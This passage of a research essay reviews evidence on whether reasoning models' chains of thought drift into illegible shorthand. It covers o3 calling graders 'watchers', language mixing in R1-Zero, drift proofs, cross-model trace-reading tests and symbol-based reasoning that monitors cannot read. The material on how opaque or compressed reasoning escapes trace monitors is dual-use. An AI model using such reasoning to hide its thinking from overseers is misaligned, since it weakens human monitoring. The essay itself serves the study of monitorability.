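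Early in this training, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a larger share of uses referred to something outside the scenario that grades or monitors the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to spot these words, whereas "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" stand out in a frequency count.

"Redwood" is a mixed case. The model must have learned the word from human text, because it is the name of a real organisation, Redwood Research. But copying doesn't explain why the model applies it to all sorts of things connected with deception, evaluation or AI safety, or why it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in these five scenarios.

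The shift in "watchers" may partly reflect a change of subject. A model that thinks about graders more often will use many words for them more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same pattern for "reward", even though it is the normal word for what a training system gives a model. A better test would count the model's words for graders at each stage, using only passages about graders. If "watchers" gradually replaced "grader" in those passages, the model's vocabulary would have changed and not just its topic.

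Schoen had also blamed capabilities training for the repetition in phrases like "disclaim disclaim", but changed position because the earlier versions did not repeat words to the same extreme degree. The more likely cause is the safety training that followed, in which OpenAI trained o3 directly on examples of reasoning. Some of the odd wording was already there, though. OpenAI quotes passages from before the safety training that include "vantage of conversation" and "makes illusions", each used only once.

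### Mixed languages and random characters

DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes closer than o3 to showing what outcome-based training does by itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took a model trained on general text, gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate, and rewarded only correct answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

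DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the original model's training text, which was mostly in English and Chinese. This fits the copying explanation, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought. But it explains only how the model learned both languages, not why R1 did slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for sticking to one.

DeepSeek restrained R1-Zero slightly by penalising it for moving away from the word probabilities of a reference copy. A fixed copy would have tied the model to its original, fairly human style, but DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty kept each version close to a recent one, but small changes could still add up, as they did in English even though each generation understood its parents.

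Language mixing hasn't consistently declined as models have improved. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% it reported for the earlier GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they appeared more often when the model was stuck in a loop.

Some strange text has no plausible human source. For example, training reinforced gibberish in Meta's CWM, especially in long software-engineering tasks. Meta stopped the gibberish from increasing by rejecting any attempt that contained a rare token to which the model had assigned a probability below about 1 in 950,000.

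*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model from the company Zyphra, attributes similar gibberish to chance. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, and the probabilities of many very unlikely tokens can add up. If 100,000 tokens each have one chance in 10 million, the model will pick one of them 1% of the time. In one trace, a Tibetan character appeared in the middle of a sensible line of reasoning, where the most likely next tokens would all have fitted. The model mostly ignores such stray tokens and continues its reasoning.

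Zyphra's researchers then stopped the model from choosing extremely unlikely tokens. In the worst version they tested, the share of answers flagged for gibberish fell from 19.9% to 0.1%. They also found that, without such a filter, training was likely to reinforce random tokens that appeared in successful attempts. Training can therefore spread meaningless text that no person wrote, and a count of strange words will include this text along with real shorthand.

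### Why other companies' traces are easier to read

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has read traces from many companies, argues in the comments on 1a3orn's essay that most reasoning models don't write like o3, which is evidence against the idea that outcome-based training produces strange language by default. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other developers write something much closer to ordinary English, even though some of them are more capable than o3 and probably had far more reinforcement learning. If strange language were the default, nostalgebraist would expect at least one other company to have ended up with a model that writes this way by following a simple recipe and not worrying about readability.

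nostalgebraist also wrote the summary that 1a3orn endorsed, and suspects that a model that starts reinforcement learning with readable reasoning may simply keep it.

Schoen, who is almost certainly the author of the longest replies, answers that these models are not evidence either way unless their developers reveal what they did to the traces. Published training recipes give this some support. The training of R1, often cited for its readable traces, began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. R1 then earned a reward equal to the share of words in each trace that were in the target language.

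Nvidia was stricter with its own model. In the coding stage described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an attempt received zero reward if its trace contained a word in a language other than the prompt's, even if the program worked. The researchers also tried a reward of −1 for mixing languages, but this hurt coding performance. They think the harsher penalty made a wrong answer in one language look good when every other attempt in the group had failed or mixed languages.

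Anthropic's models were once the standard example of readable reasoning. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said it applied reinforcement learning directly to traces until the Claude 4.5 models. It did not intend to do so after that, but those models still learned from earlier models' traces before their own reinforcement learning began. Anthropic has also disclosed that it accidentally exposed traces to the reward signal in several later models, including Claude Mythos Preview.

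Schoen concludes that there may never have been a Claude model whose traces were free of such training, and thinks that if a company's traces suddenly become tidy, researchers should ask whether the company trained them to look that way. nostalgebraist takes the same history as support for the starting-point explanation, because models from Claude 4.5 onwards inherited readable reasoning and mostly kept it, as that explanation predicts. The accidental exposure weakens this argument, but nobody has shown that exposure in 8% of episodes, with no instruction to reward clarity, would be enough to keep traces readable.

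nostalgebraist also complains that Schoen's position risks becoming impossible to refute. Unreadable traces count in its favour, while readable ones merely show that a company must have intervened. Nor does intervention always help, since OpenAI did train o3 on examples of reasoning and its traces became more repetitive. Schoen replies that this is a different kind of training from rewarding traces for looking good, and that the two need not have the same effect. R1 doesn't settle the matter either, because in Jose's 2025 tests its traces scored only slightly better for legibility than R1-Zero's.

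1a3orn objects that if OpenAI's later models inherited their odd words from o3, they and o3 count as one piece of evidence, not several. The only other independent case 1a3orn recognises is Jose's paper, whose results 1a3orn could not reproduce. 1a3orn also thinks better training would have made o3's reasoning both clearer and more effective. Schoen answers that a problem can still arise even if it is preventable.

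Schoen is right about most of the readable models, because a model trained to write clearly can't show what happens without that training. But o3 is a single line of models from one company, which has not published its full training recipe. Settling the dispute would take a model whose developers didn't train its reasoning traces toward any particular style and who described how they trained it.

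Tang and colleagues' model is the nearest public example. It had no human-written reasoning to copy and no reward for clarity beyond a basic format. An AI judge preferred its reasoning traces to those of four other leading models on 90 competition problems. This supports nostalgebraist's view, but Tang and colleagues also report that the plain version of their method produced traces that were hard to read. They kept the model close to a reference copy in the first stage. They then collected its shortest correct traces, had the model cut redundant parts, and retrained the original model on the result. The judge was also looking for coherent logic, so it might have missed a word whose meaning had changed.

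### A proof that training permits drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach the question mathematically. For a given prompt, let *P*(*r*) be the probability that a person would write a response *r*, meaning a trace and its answer, and let *π*(*r*) be the probability that the model would. They define drift as the following sum, averaged over prompts:

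drift = the sum over all responses of *P*(*r*) × ln(*P*(*r*)/*π*(*r*))

Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to produce the responses people write. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based training sets no upper limit on drift, because the reward depends only on the answer. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does set a limit. The proof shows that outcome-based training can lead to drift, but not that it will.

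They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach, and they suggest that developers may have to choose between performance and readable traces. The proof supports this less well than it seems to. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time. A model writes the same correct solutions in the same words, but makes the human mistakes only once in a million attempts. Its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001), or about 1.06, and it rises without limit as the mistakes disappear. A second model writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half. Its drift is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower than the first model's even though the first model is perfectly readable.

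Sullivan and Koller's argument is stronger for problems that people can't solve. If a model writes the reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer and then gives the right one, the words in that reasoning can no longer mean what they used to. But a model could find a new solution and explain it in ordinary English, and their measure would count that as drift too.

Their experiments bear more directly on where shorthand comes from. Models drifted more under outcome-based training than under imitation when the original model could not already do the task. In one example, a small model trained on school mathematics confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Separate runs from the same model, on the same problems, also developed different language habits. If the models were only copying, a shared source should have pushed the runs in similar directions. Copying could still play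 a part if each run happened to strengthen a different human style.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers can't control which human notes were in the training data of a finished model. They could instead train two small models from scratch on the same text, but with rough working, chat messages and other abbreviated writing removed for one of them. Both models would then go through identical outcome-based training with a length penalty, no reasoning from other models and no reward for style. If only the model trained on human notes began to abbreviate, copying would be the better explanation. If both did, training must be able to produce shorthand without a human example.

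No filter would catch every human abbreviation, so the researchers should also vary how many tokens abbreviations take. Half the models could use a vocabulary in which "Dg" is one token and "Dog" is two, and the rest could use one with those counts reversed. A model that copies people should use the same abbreviations with either vocabulary, whereas a model that is saving tokens should use whichever form takes fewer.

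Each version would need several runs on problems that the starting model can't yet solve, because Sullivan and Koller found more drift on those. The researchers would save copies of the model throughout each run and test them on passages about a fixed set of subjects, to avoid mistaking a change of topic for a change of meaning. To address the dispute over other companies' models, they could start some runs with examples of clear reasoning and then leave the traces alone. nostalgebraist would expect those traces to stay readable, while Schoen would expect the meanings of some words to shift anyway.

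A model's abbreviations could come from human notes even if the new meanings it gives to words come from training. Suppose a model that had read human notes used ten abbreviations per hundred words, and one that hadn't used two. Copying would then explain most of the first model's abbreviations, but either model might still have started calling its grader "the watchers" during training.

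## Whether another reader can follow compressed model reasoning

The direct way to test whether others can read a model's shorthand is to give the text to a reader who did not write it. Knowing where the shorthand came from does not settle the question, because an abbreviation copied from a person's notes can be harder to guess than one that arose in training. In most tests so far, the reader is another AI model. This is only a small drawback, because the monitors that check traces are usually models too.

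### Jose's gibberish and the trouble with reproducing it

Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score each trace, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. GPT-4o did not have to use the traces for any other task. Scores were higher on harder questions, and among models trained in the same way, they tended to be higher for larger models.

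DeepSeek's R1 produced some of the most striking examples when it answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. Its traces averaged 4.30, and 29.4% scored above 7. In a separate experiment, Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had models answer from the remaining text. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the illegible text had helped the models answer.

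The R1 scores did not replicate when nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the experiment with the same code and changed only the company that hosted the model. The average score fell to 2.28 and no trace scored above 5, which the judge described as "moderately legible". The new host's copy of R1 also gave more fully correct answers, 40.5% against 36.6%. On the questions that had produced the worst traces, the original copy was wrong 78% of the time and the new one 48%. nostalgebraist concluded that the original host had probably set the model up badly, so that it sometimes produced near-random tokens.

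Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Jose had also heard that the judge gave bad scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar difficulty reproducing illegible traces with open models and similar doubts about AI judges.

Jose still thinks some of the other results are interesting, and points out that garbled text could help a model somewhat even if clear text would help it more. One of those experiments collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions. Legibility had very little relation to success overall, though on many individual questions the clearer traces did noticeably better or worse. It makes sense to check that the software running the model works before trying to decode a strange trace, since a fault there may produce text with little in it to recover.

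### Letting models read one another's traces

*There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility*, a forum post, proposes a test that needs no judge. Model A writes out its reasoning, and model B uses that trace to answer the question. If B does better with the trace than without it, the trace contains something B can use. If each model gains only from its own traces, they are written in a form the other model can't use.

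Suppose that models A and B each solve 40% of a set of problems without a trace. With its own trace, A solves 80% and B solves 70%, an average of 75%. If they swap traces and both solve 75%, the other's trace helps them as much, on average, as their own. If they swap and both solve only 40%, their own traces help them by 35 percentage points more, on average, than the other's. Comparing the average with own traces to the average with swapped traces is fairer than looking at one pairing, because a weak reader or a bad writer lowers both averages.

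In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ran almost exactly this test on five open models. In each of 100 cases, the models had to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. Another model first deleted any explicit statement of the answer from each trace so that readers could not copy it. The table gives the percentage of cases that each reader got right.

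| Writer of the trace | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

The five models averaged 32.0% with their own traces and 32.6% with one another's, so there is no sign of a private code that only the writer can read. The evidence is strongest for the two small models, which gained a lot from other models' traces. GPT-OSS did best with no trace at all, so its results are weak evidence about whether it can follow good reasoning. Its score did fall to 24% when it was given Nemotron's reasoning, so that reasoning at least affected its answers.

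Sharing a trace increased the models' rate of agreement with one another from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on wrong answers. These shared errors suggest that readers used the trace, because a reader who ignored it and solved the problem alone would have no reason to make the writer's particular mistake.

Pal and colleagues also gave two small models outcome-based reinforcement learning on this task and passed their traces to the same five readers. After training, the readers' agreement rose from 11% to 39% for one model's traces and from 25% to 46% for the other's. It should have fallen if the training had pushed the traces towards a private code. However, the models were small and learned only one kind of calculation, so the result provides little evidence about the much longer training behind o3's odd vocabulary.

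All five models except GPT-OSS come from the Qwen family, which may have helped them read one another's reasoning. *CoT-X* (2025) compared eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models and found that traces worked better within a family than across families. Traces from another family still helped, though Qwen3 models benefited more from R1 traces than R1 models did from Qwen3 traces. Each family may therefore have its own way of writing traces, but these differences don't amount to separate languages.

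### How much of the help is just the answer

A model can also reach the right answer from another model's trace without understanding the reasoning. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each trace into ten pieces and gave a weaker model the first piece, then the first two, and so on. With the whole trace, the four weaker models almost matched the three stronger models that wrote the traces, even though one of the weaker models solved under 16% of the AIME mathematics problems by itself. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

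Much of this was copying. When readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers on AIME came only after the trace had stated the answer. A person who couldn't read the trace's language could do equally well by copying the last number.

The readers did better when they could continue the reasoning themselves. When they could, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the answer appeared in the trace. They could have solved some of those problems alone, but not most, since their own accuracy ranged from 16% to 46%. On the logic puzzles, where the answer has many parts, readers who could keep reasoning had typically seen 38% of the parts before they got everything right, compared with 83% for readers who answered at once. Evidently, the readers could make some use of another model's unfinished reasoning.

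Cheng and colleagues' results also weaken the inference from Jose's cut traces that the illegible words helped the model reach its answers. Cheng and colleagues did not select strange text, yet their readers mostly failed on AIME when they had to answer from an unfinished trace. Cutting a trace removes everything that came later, whether or not it was legible. To show that the illegible words mattered, Jose would need to cut legible traces at the same points and find that accuracy fell less.

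### Better solvers can be worse to read

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did this on a larger scale, with 84,396 traces from 12 open models. Their readers were two small models not specifically trained to reason. Each trace's score was the readers' accuracy averaged over many cut-off points, so if a trace was useful only at the end, that raised its score only slightly.

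GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models (81% correct), but its traces ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was 70% correct and ranked first. More accurate models tended to produce somewhat less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39), and longer traces tended to be more useful (0.68). The likely reason is that strong models skip steps that only weaker readers need, but the link with accuracy was almost as strong after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length.

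They also asked small models to judge whether traces were correct, which is closer to what a monitor does. They scored these judgments from 0 to 1, rewarding checkers for both catching wrong traces and accepting correct ones. On mathematics problems with planted errors, the checkers scored 0.93 on Kimi's traces and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On errors the two models had made themselves, the checkers scored 0.80 for Kimi and only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate model.

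On graduate-level science questions, the usefulness of a model's traces did not predict how well the checkers performed after accounting for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the small models used as checkers didn't know enough science. As with Riemann's papers, a reader may understand every symbol and still be unable to tell whether the next line follows.

All these tests used open models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually show outsiders only summaries of their leading models' reasoning. The evidence that models can read one another's reasoning therefore includes little of the text from o3 and Fable 5 that started the argument.

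Clarity ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate four kinds of trace for clarity. The researchers rated GPT-OSS's traces as significantly less clear than DAPO's, although the models in the table did slightly better on average with GPT-OSS's. Many of the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to use the traces themselves, so they were rating how clear the text seemed.

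### Shorthand that people designed

Researchers have also deliberately compressed models' reasoning, mostly to save money. Because they know how they made each kind of shorthand, it is easier to tell what a reader would need to follow it.

Chain of Draft and Sketch-of-Thought, two prompting methods from 2025, borrow from the way people take notes. Chain of Draft prompts a model to keep each step to a few words. Sketch-of-Thought has several styles of note, including bare equations and the abbreviations of particular professions, and uses whichever suits the question. Suppose a baker makes 20 rolls and has 12 left at noon. "The baker started with 20 rolls and has 12 left, so the number sold is 20 − 12 = 8" might be cut to a quarter of its length, "20 − 12 = 8". A reader who has the question loses no information, but anyone else can only check the subtraction, without knowing what it counts.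 Readers may also need a dictionary for professional abbreviations, but people have already written one. Prompting does not change the model itself, so its words keep whatever meanings they had before.

In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) compressed reasoning traces by changing the tokens while keeping the wording. Reasoning traces are full of stock phrases such as "Wait, hold on" and "Let me try", each of which normally takes a model several tokens to produce. Zhao and colleagues searched each model's traces for frequent phrases, made 250 of them into single tokens, and trained the model to use them. Software turns each new token back into its phrase, so a reader sees ordinary English.

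This shortened traces by 8.1% on average, across three models and five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy clearly fell in one of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, by 3.3 percentage points, and stayed within two points in three others. The remaining 11 results were too uncertain to place in either group. The saving is modest because most of a trace consists of numbers, equations and other details of the problem, which don't repeat in this way. Methods that delete words or steps save far more, between 20% and 73% in the studies Zhao and colleagues cite, but the reader has to supply what is missing.

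*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method that gives a model 64 new symbols with no meaning. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these symbols in place of its usual reasoning.

To make the symbols useful, the researchers first gave the model a problem, a worked solution in English, a string of random symbols and the answer. The model could attend to the English while processing the symbols, but only to the problem and the symbols while producing the answer, so any information it used from the English had to pass through the symbols' positions. The model was then trained to generate its own symbols from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewarded symbol strings that led to good answers.

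The table compares the finished method with ordinary written reasoning on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

| Test | Score with words | Tokens | Score with symbols | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
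| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025, harder competition mathematics | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost less than two percentage points. It could write at most 128 symbols, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens it used on AIME (the last row) must have been in the answer, where it could use ordinary language. Most of its text on these hardest problems was therefore still readable.

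The symbols seem to carry information. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled their order, the MATH-500 score fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the model scored before any of this training. The model also came to use a few symbols very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words. This pattern suggests that the symbols may work like words, but symbols can follow it without having anything like word meanings.

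Nothing in the training gives a symbol one fixed meaning, and its effect may depend on the problem and on the symbols around it. If each symbol did stand for a different one of 64 known ideas, the key would contain about 296 bits, and a patient reader could probably work it out from enough examples. In a later post, Ramji and colleagues wrote that they did not yet have a way to monitor the symbols in terms people can understand. Another model can't help much either, since it has never seen the symbols. A reader would need many strings paired with reasoning in English, and even those pairs would be unreliable, because the final stage of training rewards good answers without tying the symbols to the English solutions.

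Abstract Chain-of-Thought is the clearest case of reasoning outside shared language, but the model needed deliberate preparation to reason this way. When Ramji and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without that preparation, the model scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its starting score. A model is therefore unlikely to discover such a code merely because it would be efficient, though it could still gradually develop one from words that already have meanings.

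### Prose that is grammatical and hard to read

Text can become harder for people to read even when it contains no new symbols. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them recent. They examined text the models wrote for users, not reasoning traces. They counted features that slow readers down in psychological experiments, including long stacks of nouns, rare word combinations and nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it".

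To test whether the models could have written more simply, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps roughly the same content but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. Most of the difficult features became rarer. Translation would also remove unusual wording from a human stylist's prose, so the comparison with human writing is stronger evidence. All nine recent models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that normally need a living one.

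Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards dense wording, because no human reader has to understand the result. They tested part of this on a small model that turned structured data into sentences. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter version, such as one with "that" and one without. With no penalty for length and nothing keeping the model close to its original behaviour, runs settled on anything from 0% to 100% short versions. With even a small length penalty, the model used the short version nearly always in every run. It then also dropped "that" from phrases it had not practised, but it shortened only one of four unrelated constructions.

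This is better evidence for the effect of a length penalty than DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations, some of which use extra tokens. But the habits the penalty produced are mild, such as leaving out "that", which anyone who reads English can put back.

The trend can also reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text difficult to read, and clearly lower on eight of those. Clark and colleagues did not ask people to read any of the text, so nobody knows how much these features slow readers down or reduce their understanding.

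### Telling a correct expansion from a fluent one

If a trace is too dense to read, a model can be asked to write it out in full. Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *CtrlCoT* with traces that their method has shortened by deleting tokens. They ask a model to recover the original reasoning and preserve the final answer. The expanded trace reads well and reaches the same answer, which they take as a sign that the compressed version kept enough to rebuild the rest.

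Reaching the same answer is weak evidence that a reader has followed the trace, because a capable model can write a good solution whether or not the fragments contain one. Suppose a coat costs £80, a sale takes 25% off, and the buyer has a £10 voucher. The trace is "80 − 20 − 10 = 50". A model might expand this as "A quarter of £80 is £20, so the sale price is £60, and the voucher brings it down to £50." Every step is correct, and so is the answer. But the model that wrote the trace may have misread "25% off" as "£20 off". The fragments fit both explanations, and a model trained to be helpful will nearly always write the sensible one when it expands them.

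An expansion can also simply leave out part of the reasoning. *ImgCoT* (2026) gives an example in which a decoder rebuilt a trace from its compressed form but omitted the last of four rules. The paper attributes this to training that makes the compressed form preserve wording at the expense of the structure of the reasoning. A reader with only the reconstruction would see three sensible rules and no sign that a fourth was missing.

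When researchers compress a trace themselves, they can compare the expansion with the original step by step. Traces that contain mistakes are best for this comparison. If the original multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, a faithful expansion should also get 54. An expander that writes 56 is solving the problem itself instead of following the trace. Roytburg and colleagues' method of planting errors would supply as many of these traces as needed.

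Researchers can test an expansion of a model's own shorthand, which has no original to compare with, by using it to predict the model's answer when the problem changes. If the model took a quarter off the price of the coat, then raising the price to £120 should give 120 − 30 − 10 = £80. If it took off £20, the answer should be £90. Since a model's answers vary between attempts, researchers would need to run the changed problem many times. They should also choose changes for which the two readings predict different answers. Both predict the same answer at the original price, so repeating the original problem can't distinguish them.

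Asking several models to expand the same trace is easier but less reliable. Cheng and colleagues found that when several readers agreed on an AIME answer, it was often because the trace had already stated it. Models trained on similar text may also fill a gap with the same plausible guess. Disagreement between models is more useful because it shows where the trace is ambiguous.

Even a correct expansion of compressed reasoning may not show a monitor which steps mattered to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured a step's importance by how much including it changed the model's expected success over many runs. They asked AI judges to identify the important steps from the text, and the more capable judges did only slightly better than a simple baseline.
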